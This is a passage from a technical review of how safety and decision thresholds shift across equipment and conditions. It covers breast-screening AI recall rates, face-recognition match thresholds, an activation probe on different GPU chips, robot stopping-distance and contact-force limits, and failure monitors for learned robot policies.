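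Mackenzie and colleagues also checked how much machine settings vary across the UK. They collected the settings stored with test images from 498 machines, covering most of those in the national screening programme, and found seven models. Each model had two to seven versions of its control software in use, and three to ten versions or settings of its image processing. Of the 75 Siemens machines, 45 used more than the maker's standard dose, and eight of those used 150% of it. Five screening units had Fujifilm machines, and each unit processed its images differently.

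A separate threshold for each machine model would therefore still cover a mix of software versions, doses and processing styles. The audit did not run any scoring software, so we can't tell from it how many of these differences matter. Some updates probably don't change the images, but suppliers' release notes are not always complete, and a hospital sometimes can't reverse an update that causes problems.

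Few hospitals store raw images, but one that did could test an upgrade in advance by processing the same women's images with the old and new software and comparing the scores. Differences between women could not then explain a change in scores. Mackenzie and colleagues also see a strong case for training scoring programs on raw images, because raw images change less between software versions.

### Two Hologic models and a live trial

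Google's breast-screening system also recalled a larger share of women scanned on a newer Hologic model. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested the system on past mammograms from 115,973 women at five NHS screening services, with a separate threshold for each service. The results were broadly consistent across Hologic, GE and Siemens machines. Within Hologic, however, the system recalled 6.3% of the 77,840 women scanned on the older Lorad Selenia and 10.9% of the 4,692 scanned on the Selenia Dimensions. These were different women, so the machine may not explain the whole gap, but Mia also recalled far too many women on the Dimensions after it was calibrated on machine models that included the Lorad.

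The researchers then ran the system on 9,266 new screenings at 12 London sites from November 2023 to February 2024, without letting it influence anyone's care. They set the initial thresholds using the older data. After about two weeks, they found the recall rates too high and adjusted the thresholds.

| Recall rate | Service 1 | Service 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Google's system, initial threshold | 11.3% | 12.3% |
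| First human reader, same period | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| Google's system, adjusted threshold | 6.7% | 10% |
| First human reader, same period | 4.7% | 4.7% |

Under the initial thresholds, the system would have recalled about 440 of 3,678 women, while the first readers recalled about 175. The researchers aimed for a recall rate no more than two percentage points above the first reader's. Service 1 barely met this target after the adjustment, but Service 2's rate was still more than five points above its first reader's.

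AUROC was 0.98 in both the older data and the live trial, so it did not reveal the problem. The live figure is based on only 73 cancers, so a small drop in ranking accuracy could have gone unnoticed, though a large one would probably have shown up.

Kelly and colleagues suspect three causes: newer machines, a different mix of women, and human readers who had become more selective. The readers could have widened the gap by recalling fewer women themselves, but they can't have affected the system's own recall rate, because it scores images without them and its threshold was fixed. In the older data, the system had recalled 10.9% of women imaged on the Selenia Dimensions, close to the live rates, so the newer machines could account for much of the rise. But the mix of women also varied, and the trial could not separate the two causes. Cancer was more common in the weeks after the adjustment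 than before it, and recall rates changed a good deal from week to week.

Local thresholds did not prevent this failure. For a companion study, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026), the developer used 10,000 cases from each screening centre to choose that centre's threshold. This approach is weak because, as *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* (2023) points out, it assumes a site's past data will keep representing its new patients. In London, data from around 2016 had to represent women scanned in 2023.

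The early review also could not reliably measure missed cancers, because those counts take years, whereas recall rates were available within two weeks. Adjusting a threshold using recall rates alone is therefore risky on a machine like the Philips in Switzerland. Ranking performance also varies a great deal between screening programmes. Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, combined 14 studies and found an average AUROC of 0.89, but calculated that the figure in a new setting could plausibly fall between 0.73 and 0.96. They conclude that each programme needs to test a system locally before using it.

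### Match thresholds in face recognition

Face recognition has the same problem with ordinary cameras. At an automatic passport gate, software computes a similarity score between a live picture and the photograph in the passport. The gate opens if the score is above a threshold, so a threshold that is too low lets impostors through. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between two different people that score above the threshold. The false non-match rate is the share of genuine travellers the gate turns away.

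Raw scores from different algorithms are not comparable. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a talk from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), shows four algorithms comparing photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart.

| Algorithm | Score | Different-person pairs scoring at least as high | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia, 2024 | 6803.72 | fewer than 1 in 2 million | Strong match |
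| Paravision, 2025 | 0.4118 | fewer than 1 in 2 million | Strong match |
| Cogent Thales, 2014 | 2521 | about 1 in 2 | Failed match |
| NEC, 2014 | 0.562 | 1 in 500 | Failed match |

A contractual minimum score of 0.5 would reject Paravision's strong match and accept NEC's failed one. A buyer can instead specify a false match rate and look up the threshold that produces it for the chosen algorithm. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2017) plotted the false match rate against the threshold for this purpose.

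The same report warned that the rate also varies with people's ethnicity, age and sex. In its current tests, NIST sets each algorithm's threshold to give an overall false match rate of 0.00003, or about 1 in 33,000. Grother reports results for one algorithm at such a threshold, for pairs of men aged 20 to 35. It wrongly matched about 1 in 24,000 pairs when both men were born in Poland and about 1 in 1,550 when both were born in Ghana, or 15 times as many. Even the Polish rate is above the overall target, presumably because the overall figure includes pairs of people from different regions, whom the algorithm rarely confuses.

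NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that these gaps appear even with good photographs, when an algorithm's scores for one group are higher than for another. One possible cause is that the group was under-represented in the training images. An operator could raise the threshold until the worst-affected group met the target, but the gate would then turn away more genuine travellers from every group.

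Cameras mostly cause the opposite error, false non-matches. According to NIST, underexposing dark-skinned people or overexposing fair-skinned people raises the false non-match rate. So does photographing very tall or short travellers from an angle because nobody adjusted the camera. Two airports could therefore use the same algorithm and threshold but turn away different numbers of genuine travellers because their lighting and camera mounts differ.

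Some poor images also increase false matches. In one of Grother's examples, the algorithm gave two different people a high similarity score when one of the pictures measured only 32 by 24 pixels. Turning the head to the side increased both kinds of error. Grother advises keeping such images away from the algorithm, which in practice means checking image quality before the comparison.

### Changing the chip instead of the sensor

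A new sensor changes the data that reaches the software, whereas a new chip changes only the arithmetic. The results usually differ in the last few digits, because chips can add long lists of numbers in different orders and round differently.

Shire and Kim measured how changing chips affects an activation probe. They ran the same copy of Mistral-7B, an openly available language model, on two Nvidia chips, the V100 and the newer A100, with the same prompts, probe design and threshold rule. The model's hidden states matched exactly at only 1 of the 17 layers they compared. They had set a limit in advance of 0.0001 for the difference at each layer, and the A100 results exceeded it.

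The false-positive rate was nearly the same on both chips. At every layer, the rate on the A100 was between 0.9995 and 1.0029 times the rate on the V100. With a 1% target and 10,000 harmless prompts, that means at most 0.3 false alarms beyond the usual 100. The choice of prompts used to set the threshold mattered more, since the ratio varied by up to about 2% across other splits of the prompts. On a separate set of 250 safe prompts, the share flagged differed between the chips by less than 0.02 percentage points.

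This is probably because rounding errors are tiny compared with the spread of the scores and do not consistently raise or lower them. Only prompts with scores almost exactly at the threshold can cross it, and about as many cross upwards as downwards. In contrast, the mammography upgrade in Scotland seems to have shifted many healthy women's scores in the same direction.

This result covers only one model and one pair of chips. A team that also compresses its model to fit a cheaper chip changes far more than the rounding, and needs to treat the move as a model update. When only the chip changes, the operator can easily test the threshold by running the same stored prompts on both chips and counting how many score above it on each. This count is more informative than comparing the hidden states, which would have led the operator to reject a harmless change here. Comparing the images would have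 been just as misleading in Scotland, where the upgrade was almost invisible even though the recall rate tripled.

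## Robot bodies: stopping distances and contact limits

A safety threshold set for one robot arm can be dangerous on another, even with the same sensor and software, because the new arm may take longer to stop or hit harder at the same speed. The standards for industrial robots describe four ways for people and robots to share a space, and two of them depend heavily on the robot's body. In speed and separation monitoring, a sensor tracks people's distance from the robot, which stops before anyone can reach it. Power and force limiting allows contact, but only below set limits, such as 140 newtons of force on a clamped chest.

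ISO/TS 15066 detailed both methods in 2016. Most of its content is now in ISO 10218-2:2025, the standard for building robots into workplaces. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) compared the documents clause by clause in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*. The formula for the separation distance is now in Annex L, which is binding. The force and pressure limits for 29 body regions are in Annex M, which is formally only guidance. However, the main text refers to Annex M, and clause 6.3.3 requires integrators (the companies that install robots) to measure contact forces and pressures.

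According to *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026), the contact limits did not change, so a contract that cites ISO/TS 15066 for them still refers to the current values. ISO (2025) still lists the technical specification as a complement to the new standard, and Zanella and colleagues expect it to be revised under the same number.

### When a robot must begin to stop

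In speed and separation monitoring, the outcome limit is that the robot has stopped by the time a person reaches it. The trigger is a distance, S:

S = v_h × (T_r + T_s) + v_r × T_r + B + C + Z_d + Z_r.

The first term is the distance the person covers, at speed v_h, during the system's reaction time T_r and the robot's braking time T_s. The robot moves at speed v_r until the brakes engage, then travels the braking distance B. C is the distance a hand or arm can reach into the sensing field before the sensor detects it. For a light curtain, a row of light beams across an opening, C is 8 × (d − 14) millimetres, where d is the size in millimetres of the smallest object the curtain reliably detects. A curtain with a d of 30 therefore adds 128 millimetres. Z_d and Z_r are the errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

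*Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) gives values for a UR5, a small industrial arm. The arm moves at 0.3 m/s, reacts in 0.08 seconds and takes another 0.15 seconds to stop. C is 0.08 metres and each position error is 0.02 metres. The paper assumes that people in its small workspace approach at 0.8 m/s, which gives a distance of about 0.35 metres if the arm brakes evenly. ISO 13855, the standard on where to place protective sensors, uses 1.6 m/s for a walking person, which raises the distance to 0.53 metres.

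The table starts from the second figure. One column changes only the braking time. The other changes only the sensor, which is 0.1 seconds slower and has a position error 0.1 metres larger.

| Distance in metres | UR5 values | Braking takes 0.45 s | Slower, less accurate sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person's movement | 0.37 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| Robot's movement before braking | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Braking distance | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
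| Intrusion into the sensing field | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Position errors | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Total | 0.53 | 1.06 | 0.82 |

Slower braking doubles the required trigger distance, mostly because the person keeps walking while the robot brakes. The robot's own braking distance grows by less than 5 centimetres. If a factory fitted the slower-braking arm and kept the trigger at 0.53 metres, the monitor would fail open because the stop would begin too late. In the worst case, the person would reach the arm about 0.2 seconds after crossing the trigger distance, while the arm was still moving at about 0.2 m/s.

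The required distance can also change on one robot as its brakes wear. In a worked example in *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026), weaker brakes, 60 milliseconds of extra reaction time and a larger sensing error increase it from about 1.90 to 2.86 metres. The brakes account for 0.70 metres of the increase, the delay for 0.16 and the sensing error for 0.10. A person 2 metres from the robot would have been just far enough away before these changes but 0.86 metres too close afterwards. The paper recommends calculating the distance from validated worst-case bounds instead of the latest measurements.

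A controller can also recalculate the distance as the robot moves. The factory system in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) does so every 0.1 seconds, surrounding each part of the arm with a stop zone that grows as the arm speeds up. Production took 11% longer than it would have without safety stops. The calculation adapts to speed but still requires the particular robot's reaction time and braking performance.

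### How fast a robot may touch someone

For contact, the standards convert a force limit into a speed limit using a simple collision model. The robot moves at speed v and has an effective mass m_R, the mass a person would feel in the impact. The body part it hits is at rest and has an effective mass m_H. The person's tissue acts as a spring of stiffness k between them.

The force peaks when the spring is most compressed, and at that moment the robot and the body part move at the same speed. Conservation of momentum gives that speed as v × m_R/(m_R + m_H). The kinetic energy of the two together is then lower than the robot's original energy by

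½ μ v², where μ = m_R × m_H/(m_R + m_H).

This energy has gone into the spring. A spring pressed with force F stores F²/(2k), so setting the two equal gives the speed at which the force just reaches the limit F:

v = F/√(μk).

ISO/TS 15066 derives the same formula by assuming the robot does not bounce off. Zanella and colleagues show that this assumption is unnecessary, because any rebound happens after the force peaks.

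Under the standard, a robot's effective mass is generally its payload plus half the mass of its moving parts. Zanella and colleagues calculate about 5.5 kg for a Franka Emika Panda, a light research arm, with nothing attached. An arm with 60 kg of moving parts and a 10 kg payload has an effective mass of 40 kg. The table compares the two arms, using ISO/TS 15066's stiffness and body mass for the chest (25 newtons per millimetre and 40 kg) and the hand (75 newtons per millimetre and 0.6 kg). A clamped body part can't move away, so m_H becomes infinite and μ equals the robot's effective mass.

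| Contact | Force limit | Light arm (5.5 kg) | Heavy arm (40 kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest, free to move | 280 N | 0.81 m/s | 0.40 m/s |
| Chest, clamped | 140 N | 0.38 m/s | 0.14 m/s |
| Hand, free to move | 280 N | 1.39 m/s | 1.33 m/s |
| Hand, clamped | 140 N | 0.22 m/s | 0.08 m/s |

Under the same contact limit for the chest, the heavy arm must move at half the speed of the light one. The arm's mass makes almost no difference for a free hand, because either arm knocks the hand aside. If the hand is trapped against a table, however, the heavy arm must move at little more than a third of the light arm's speed.

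ISO/TS 15066 lowers the force limit for slow or clamped contact, but its speed formula still uses the hand's own small mass. The formula would therefore allow the light arm to move at 0.70 m/s near a hand it could trap, about three times the speed in the table. Zanella and colleagues conclude that the standard's method may understate the danger in such cases, especially for the neck, arms and hands.

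The mass a person feels in a collision depends on the arm's posture and the direction of the impact, so the standard's rule for the robot's mass is too cautious in some postures and not cautious enough in others. The standard limits both pressure and force, so the tool can also affect the permitted speed. If pressure is the tighter limit, halving the tool's contact area halves the permitted speed.

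A single speed that is safe for every contact would be very low. Zanella and colleagues calculate about 0.10 m/s for the Panda if it might clamp someone's face, compared with an average of 1.55 m/s if it can only hit a chest that is free to move. Most factories lack sensors that can reliably tell these situations apart, so they have to assume the most dangerous one.

### Collision triggers and measurements on site

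Many arms detect contact by measuring motor current, which is roughly proportional to torque, or turning force. The controller calculates the torque each joint should need to move the arm, tool and payload, and subtracts it from the torque estimated from the current. If the difference exceeds a threshold in either direction, the arm stops.

Suppose a robot arm stops when the unexpected torque at its shoulder joint reaches a threshold of 20 newton-metres. A push of 25 newtons at the end of the arm triggers a stop when the arm is stretched out to 0.8 metres, but it takes 50 newtons when the arm is folded to 0.4 metres. If someone fits a tool 2 kg heavier than the one in the settings, holding it at full stretch takes about 16 newton-metres more than the controller is set to allow for, which uses up most of the threshold before anything touches the arm.

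If the arm rises into an obstacle, it stops at about 5 newtons, and ordinary acceleration could cause false alarms. If it comes down on someone's hand, the hand supports some of the weight and reduces the torque, so it takes about 45 newtons to trigger a stop. The same setting therefore makes the monitor stop the arm too readily as it rises and too late as it descends, when it could trap a hand against a table.

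Operators have to set the trigger for each combination of robot, tool and payload. Gear friction also affects the motor current and changes with temperature and wear, so even two arms of the same model may need different margins.

A collision trigger is also too slow to replace a speed limit. If the heavy arm listed in the table hit a clamped hand at 0.25 m/s, the force would reach about 180 newtons within 10 milliseconds, which is above the force limit. The approach speed determines most of this first peak, and the trigger limits how long and how hard the arm presses afterward.

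The formula simplifies both bodies, so integrators also have to measure the contact force. They place a measuring device where the robot could hit or trap someone, then run the robot's real program with its real tool and load. The device has a spring and a layer of damping material that imitate the affected body part. Integrators can then compare the force in the first half-second with the limit for brief impacts, and any later force with the limit for sustained contact. Annex N gives guidance on the device and the procedure. However, a measurement at the wrong point could miss the highest force, and Hartmann and colleagues point out that choosing the critical points still takes experience.

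*Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) compared the formula's speed limits with measured impacts from two arms, a UR10e and a KUKA iiwa, under the same 280-newton limit. When the arms had a soft cover, the predictions were more accurate overall if the formula included the cover's stiffness and thickness. Fitting or removing a cover is therefore another reason to recalculate the speed limit and measure the impact forces again.

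The 2025 standard also requires checksums on safety settings, which reveal whether someone has changed the settings but would not detect a new gripper if the settings stayed the same. The standard requires the instruction handbook to list effective masses, contact areas and stopping distances, so a buyer can at least compare those figures with the installed equipment.

### Where the contact limits come from

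The contact limits rest on weaker evidence than their precision suggests. The pressure limits come from tests on 100 healthy adult volunteers, in which researchers at the University of Mainz pressed slowly on each part of the body until it began to hurt. A moving robot usually strikes before it presses. For impacts shorter than half a second, ISO/TS 15066 doubles the slow-pressing limits for most of the body, but not for the face or skull. The doubling is based on earlier research into brief impacts, not on tests of these volunteers. More recent experiments have measured pain in actual impacts, and the specification says its values are expected to change as such evidence accumulates.

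Evidence on injury is more limited. Zanella and colleagues explain that most of it comes from corpses, crash-test dummies and reconstructed accidents, which provide little information about bruises and other mild injuries in living people. Pain normally begins before injury, so a limit based on pain should be cautious for people like the volunteers, but it is less clear that it protects a child or a frail older person. ISO 10218-2 does not cover places open to the public, so a shop or care home that adopts its force limits is applying them to people they were not meant to cover.

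### Robots that fall when they stop

An ordinary robot arm can stop safely by cutting power to its motors and applying its brakes, but a walking humanoid falls over without power. It has to keep balancing after it stops, so its safety depends on the balancing software.

*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports stopping tests at Siemens with a Unitree G1 humanoid behind a light curtain. In normal operation, the light curtain, safety controller and wireless link together took about 0.1 seconds to pass on a stop command, and the robot then took 0.3 to 1.0 seconds to stop. The robot can stop quickly with both feet on the ground, but in mid-step it has to place its foot first. Braking too hard can cause a fall, so a stricter stop is not always safer.

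Ding and colleagues put the worst-case total at about 1.1 seconds, and a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers nearly 1.8 metres in that time. That total assumes the wireless link's usual delay, but the delay can reach up to 192 milliseconds before the system treats the connection as lost. At that limit, the total rises to almost 1.3 seconds and the distance to about 2 metres. These distances include only the person's movement, and the robot may also be walking towards the person.

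When the researchers deliberately cut the connection, the robot stopped without falling in all 12 trials. That is encouraging, but 12 trials can't rule out a fall rate as high as one in five stops. For ordinary machines, engineers can calculate how often the switches that cut the power will fail dangerously. In a Siemens reference design, the rate is between one and two failures per billion hours. No such figure exists for the G1's balancing software.

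A stopping method in *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) brought a simulated G1 to a stable stand from 96.4% of 179,650 starting states, leaving about 6,500 failures. According to the paper, a controlled fall can be safer than forcing the robot to stay upright during a fast run or sharp turn. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that Agility Robotics' Digit 5 can stop or sit down when people are near, and that it is designed to work without the barriers that earlier Digits needed. Sitting down reduces the distance the robot would fall if it lost power.

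ISO 25785-1 will be the safety standard for industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced, whether on legs or wheels. In June 2026, ISO still listed it as a committee draft under consultation. A separate second part will cover installing these robots in workplaces. Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the drafting, says in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, so publication before mid-2028 looks unlikely.

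China has moved faster, with six national standards for humanoid robots that take effect on 1 April 2027. Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026) reports that the standards recommend a top speed of 0.5 m/s near people. A single top speed is easy to check, but the force of an impact also depends on the robot's mass. Under the contact formula, a robot with an effective mass of 40 kg moving at 0.5 m/s would hit a person's chest with about 350 newtons, which is over the 280-newton limit.

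## Failure monitors for learned robot policies

A robot can stay within every force and distance limit and still drop a pan or put the wrong part into a machine. Such failures are common in robots that run on a learned policy, a program that has learned from examples which movements to make. A vision-language-action model is a policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. *SAFE* (2025), which presents a monitor for these models, reports that they succeed in 80% to 90% of attempts at familiar tasks but only 30% to 60% at new ones.

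A failure monitor scores each attempt at a task, called an episode, while the robot is still working. If the score passes a threshold, the robot can stop, back up or wait for a person. The monitor predicts task failure rather than injury. Operators still need the braking distances and contact limits because a robot can injure someone even when it completes its task.

### How a score becomes an alarm

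At each call, a vision-language-action model receives the latest images, the instruction and the robot's state, and outputs a sequence of upcoming movements. The robot carries out the first few and then calls the model again.

SAFE's monitor copies the numbers in the model's final layer at each call, just before the model converts them into movements. A small network g turns them into a single value, and a function σ squeezes that value to between 0 and 1. In the simpler of two versions, the score is the running total:

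s_t = σ(g(e_1)) + σ(g(e_2)) + … + σ(g(e_t)),

where e_t stands for the final-layer numbers at call t. The researchers train the network on successful and failed episodes. They label each episode only as a success or a failure, so nobody has to mark the moment when things went wrong.

A running total grows even in a good episode, so the threshold has to grow too. To set it, the researchers run the monitor on successful episodes and compute

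δ_t = μ_t + h_t,

where μ_t is the average score at call t and h_t is a margin. They make the margin wide enough that only a chosen share of successful episodes, such as 10%, should ever cross the threshold, provided that new episodes resemble the calibration set. The monitor raises an alarm the first time s_t exceeds δ_t.

Suppose each call adds about 0.1 to the score in a successful episode, and an episode lasts 50 calls. A fixed threshold would have to be above 5 to avoid constant false alarms. If an episode goes wrong from the start and each call adds 0.5, the score passes a fixed threshold of 6 at the 13th call. If the threshold is instead set 1 above the average score of successful episodes at the same call, the score passes it at the third call.

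In simulation, this version of SAFE had an average AUROC of 0.81 on tasks from its training and 0.78 on new ones. A cruder score, based on how far the internal numbers lie from those of past successes and failures, fell from 0.88 on training tasks to 0.53 on new ones in one simulator. SAFE therefore ranked failures above successes almost as well on new tasks, but the policy and the robot stayed the same.

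Failed episodes usually run until a time limit, which can make a monitor look better than it is. Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, calculate that on one set of simulated tasks, an alarm based only on elapsed time would catch every failure at a false-positive rate of 10%, though it would be useless as a warning. They therefore compare scores only up to the length of a task's shortest episode, which reduces the AUROC of elapsed time to 0.5.

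The same researchers tested SAFE's threshold in simulations where the lighting, objects or camera changed during testing. The target false-positive rate, meaning the share of successful episodes that the monitor stops, was 10%. The actual rate ranged from 8.2% to 23.2%, depending on the set of tasks.

### Learning only from successful episodes

SAFE needs examples of failure, which can be dangerous to collect and impossible to list in full. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) shows how varied failures can be, even for one policy that places a square on a peg. The square slipped from the gripper early or late, landed on the peg at several tilts, or never left the table.

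The FAIL-Detect monitor learns only from successful episodes. In the preferred version, a network converts the camera images and robot state into a point in an abstract space. Familiar observations land near the centre and unfamiliar ones farther out, so the monitor uses distance from the centre as its score. The threshold again varies over the episode.

But an unfamiliar scene does not always lead to failure. FIPER, the monitor in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025), raises an alarm only if two signs appear together. The first is again unfamiliarity, which FIPER measures with two small networks that receive the same features. One has fixed random weights, and the other learns to reproduce its outputs on successful episodes. The score is the difference between the two outputs, which is small for familiar observations and larger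 for unfamiliar ones.

The second sign is indecision. At each call, the policy generates a batch of alternative plans, and the monitor measures how scattered they are. It uses entropy instead of variance because a robot may have two good options, such as passing an obstacle on the left or the right. The plans then form two tight clusters, with high variance but low entropy. The monitor adds up each score over the last few calls and compares the total with that score's threshold.

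Römer and colleagues calibrated the thresholds on 50 successful episodes for each simulated task and 10 for each real one. They tried several rules with the same two scores, and the results varied widely.

| Alarm if | Threshold rule | Failures caught | Successful episodes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores are high | Average plus margin, varying over time | 72% | 16% |
| Both scores are high | One constant value | 59% | 13% |
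| Both scores are high | Separate quantile at each moment | 91% | 35% |
| Either score is high | Average plus margin, varying over time | 98% | 82% |

These figures are averages over five tasks and over false-positive targets from 1% to 10%, so every rule overshot its target. The test episodes included scenes that the researchers deliberately altered, and the promised rate does not apply to those scenes. The third rule can overshoot even in familiar scenes, because it limits false alarms per moment rather than per episode.

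*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) uses a constant threshold because some of its real tasks vary greatly in length. If one successful episode takes twice as long as another, the 50th call falls at a different stage of each, and an average over both means little. The monitor also uses two scores, either of which can trigger the alarm. One measures how far the policy's internal features lie from those in its training data. The other measures how much each new plan differs from the unexecuted part of the previous plan.

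### Cluttered scenes and reworded instructions

A calibration set reflects the conditions in which it was recorded. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati et al., 2026) calibrated SAFE's monitor on standard scenes, then ran it with clutter, different lighting, new objects and reworded instructions. The experiments used three vision-language-action models (OpenVLA, π0 and π0-FAST), in simulation and on a real Franka arm.

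They also tried two repairs, separately and together, using extra episodes with changes such as distracting objects or reworded instructions. One repair reset the threshold on these episodes without changing the monitor's small network. The other retrained the network on them.

The table shows results for a 10% false-positive target. F1 combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are real, and its maximum is 1.

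| F1 at a 10% target | π0, simulated | OpenVLA, simulated | π0, real arm | π0-FAST, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original monitor | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.17 | 0.63 |
| New threshold only | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.62 |
| Retrained network only | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.45 | 0.77 |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Alarm in every episode | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.77 |

On the real arm with π0, the original monitor had an F1 of 0.17, which means it caught only about one failure in ten if at least half of its alarms were real. A new threshold made almost no difference there and clearly helped in only one of the four settings. Retraining the network helped in all four, which suggests that the new conditions had made the monitor worse at ranking episodes as well as shifting its scores.

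On the real arm, adding the new threshold to the retrained network made the results worse. Successful episodes in unusual scenes probably score higher than those in ordinary scenes, so including them in the calibration set raises the threshold and causes the monitor to miss more failures.

With π0 on the real arm, every version of the monitor had a lower F1 than raising an alarm in every episode. F1 does not count successful episodes that correctly get no alarm, so it overstates how useful constant alarms would be in a workplace. Even so, these monitors were not ready for use. Each real-arm threshold was also set from only 14 to 31 successful episodes.

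Adding more kinds of variation did not reliably help either. In simulation, a monitor trained and calibrated on a wide mix of changes to lighting, textures and wording generally did worse than one that used only distracting objects and paraphrases.

### A new task or policy version

Jadhav and colleagues tested how monitors handle a change of task, using 434 recorded episodes from real SO-101 arms running four vision-language-action models. They trained a monitor on 10 episodes of one task, ran it on more recordings of that task, and then switched to another task without warning. The frozen monitor's average AUROC was 0.62 on the first task and 0.536 after the switch, which is little better than chance. Choosing a new threshold can't fix this, because the monitor's scores themselves rank failures less accurately.

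Their own monitor keeps learning by refitting only its last layer after each episode, based on whether the robot succeeded or failed. A penalty holds the new weights close to the original ones while there are few outcomes to learn from. After the switch, this monitor reached an average AUROC of 0.656. A monitor retrained from scratch on the new task, starting at the switch, reached 0.613.

| AUROC | Frozen, before the switch | Frozen, after | Last layer refitted, after |
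|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 0.565 | 0.492 | 0.656 |
| π0.5 | 0.723 | 0.552 | 0.616 |
| π0 | 0.582 | 0.581 | 0.688 |
| MolmoAct 2 | 0.608 | 0.517 | 0.666 |
| Average | 0.62 | 0.536 | 0.656 |

The averages hide large differences. The frozen monitor lost most with π0.5 and nothing with π0, where it had been weak from the start.

Refitting also takes time to work. In the first 10 episodes after a switch, the refitted and frozen monitors both had an AUROC of 0.53. By episodes 21 to 30, the refitted monitor had reached 0.71, while the frozen one was at 0.51. Refitting depends on someone recording how each episode ended, and the refitted monitor's AUROC fell by 0.06 when half of the outcomes were missing. Before any switch, its AUROC was slightly lower than the frozen monitor's, at 0.56 against 0.62.

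All of these monitors were weak. If the scores for successes and failures followed bell curves of equal width, a monitor with a 10% false-positive rate would catch about 12% of failures at an AUROC of 0.536, 20% at 0.62 and 24% at 0.656. Each monitor had only five calibration episodes, too few to measure a false-positive rate of 10%.

The cause of the drop is also unclear, because each task had its own fine-tuned version of the model. Of the 40 switches, 38 changed both the task and the policy's weights, and two changed only the policy version. SAFE's monitor lost little performance when only the task changed, so the new weights may have caused much of the drop. But this comparison is weak, because SAFE's monitor was trained on several tasks at once and on far more episodes.

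### Disturbed camera images

A camera can get knocked or start to shake while the task and policy stay the same. Mahato and Ren (2026) imitated such problems in simulation in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* by altering the images before they reached OpenVLA. Covering part of the image with a black rectangle cut successful episodes from 57 to 17 out of 100. They then trained an activation probe to recognise the steps just before a failure.

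The probe had an AUROC of 0.972 in failed episodes with the rectangle, but only 0.689 in failed episodes with an image shifted to imitate camera jitter. Training and testing used the same tasks, starting positions and random seed, so both figures are probably higher than they would be on fresh episodes.

Even the probe with an AUROC of 0.972 gave too many warnings. Mahato and Ren set its threshold so that only 5% of steps in undisturbed episodes exceeded it, but the probe still gave an average of 3.32 warnings per undisturbed episode. Some of these warnings may have been justified, since OpenVLA failed 43 of 100 undisturbed episodes in an earlier run.

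Jadhav and colleagues moved the simulated camera by 2 to 5 centimetres and 2 to 5 degrees. On their test tasks, this raised the policy's failure rate from 12–26% to 29–50%. Moving the camera therefore changes the base rate of failure as well as the monitor's scores. Refitting the monitor's last layer raised AUROC by about 0.065 in two of the five sets of test tasks and hardly changed it in the other three.

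### Policies that fail in different ways

Some monitors check only the movements a policy commands, not its internal features. This makes them easy to attach to a new policy, but the new policy may fail differently. Gupta (2026) compared three types of policy over 450 simulated episodes in *How VLAs Fail Differently*. VQ-BeT picks movements from a learned list, which can make the robot jump from one to the next. Diffusion Policy starts from random noise and gradually refines it into a smooth path. ACT plans in blocks, and the robot moves smoothly within each block but may jolt between them.

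Gupta tested how well several signals separated failed episodes from successful ones. The signals included jerk, which is the rate at which acceleration changes, and the reversal rate, which is how often a joint's commanded movement changes direction.

| AUROC for predicting failure | VQ-BeT | Diffusion Policy | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jerk | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| Speed-limit violations | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
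| Reversal rate | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.91 |

VQ-BeT and Diffusion Policy performed the same task, pushing a T-shaped block onto a target, and failed about equally often. Jerk predicted VQ-BeT's failures well, but its AUROC for Diffusion Policy's failures was no better than chance, with an uncertainty range of 0.30 to 0.54. Diffusion Policy tended to fail by stalling smoothly, so an operator who switched to it from VQ-BeT would need a different signal rather than a new jerk threshold.

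The study tested ACT only on a different task, in which a two-armed robot with 14 joints hands over a cube, so ACT's middling result for jerk could come from the policy, the task or the robot. The study also tested only one model of each type, and the AUROC figures come from 100 episodes for each of the first two models and 50 for ACT.

Speed-limit violations predicted failure poorly, although Gupta describes speed checks as the most common safety mechanism in the code that runs learned robot policies. The checks are still worth keeping because they also limit the force of a collision.

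Seligmann and colleagues found a similar reversal on a real robot doing a long kitchen task. They compared two signals by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. With the X-VLA model, the distance of internal features from the training data scored 1.00, and disagreement between successive batches of plans scored 0.30. With π0.5, the same signals scored 0.62 and 0.92. The scores are not directly comparable between policies because the measure depends on how often a policy fails, but different failure rates alone would not explain the reversal.

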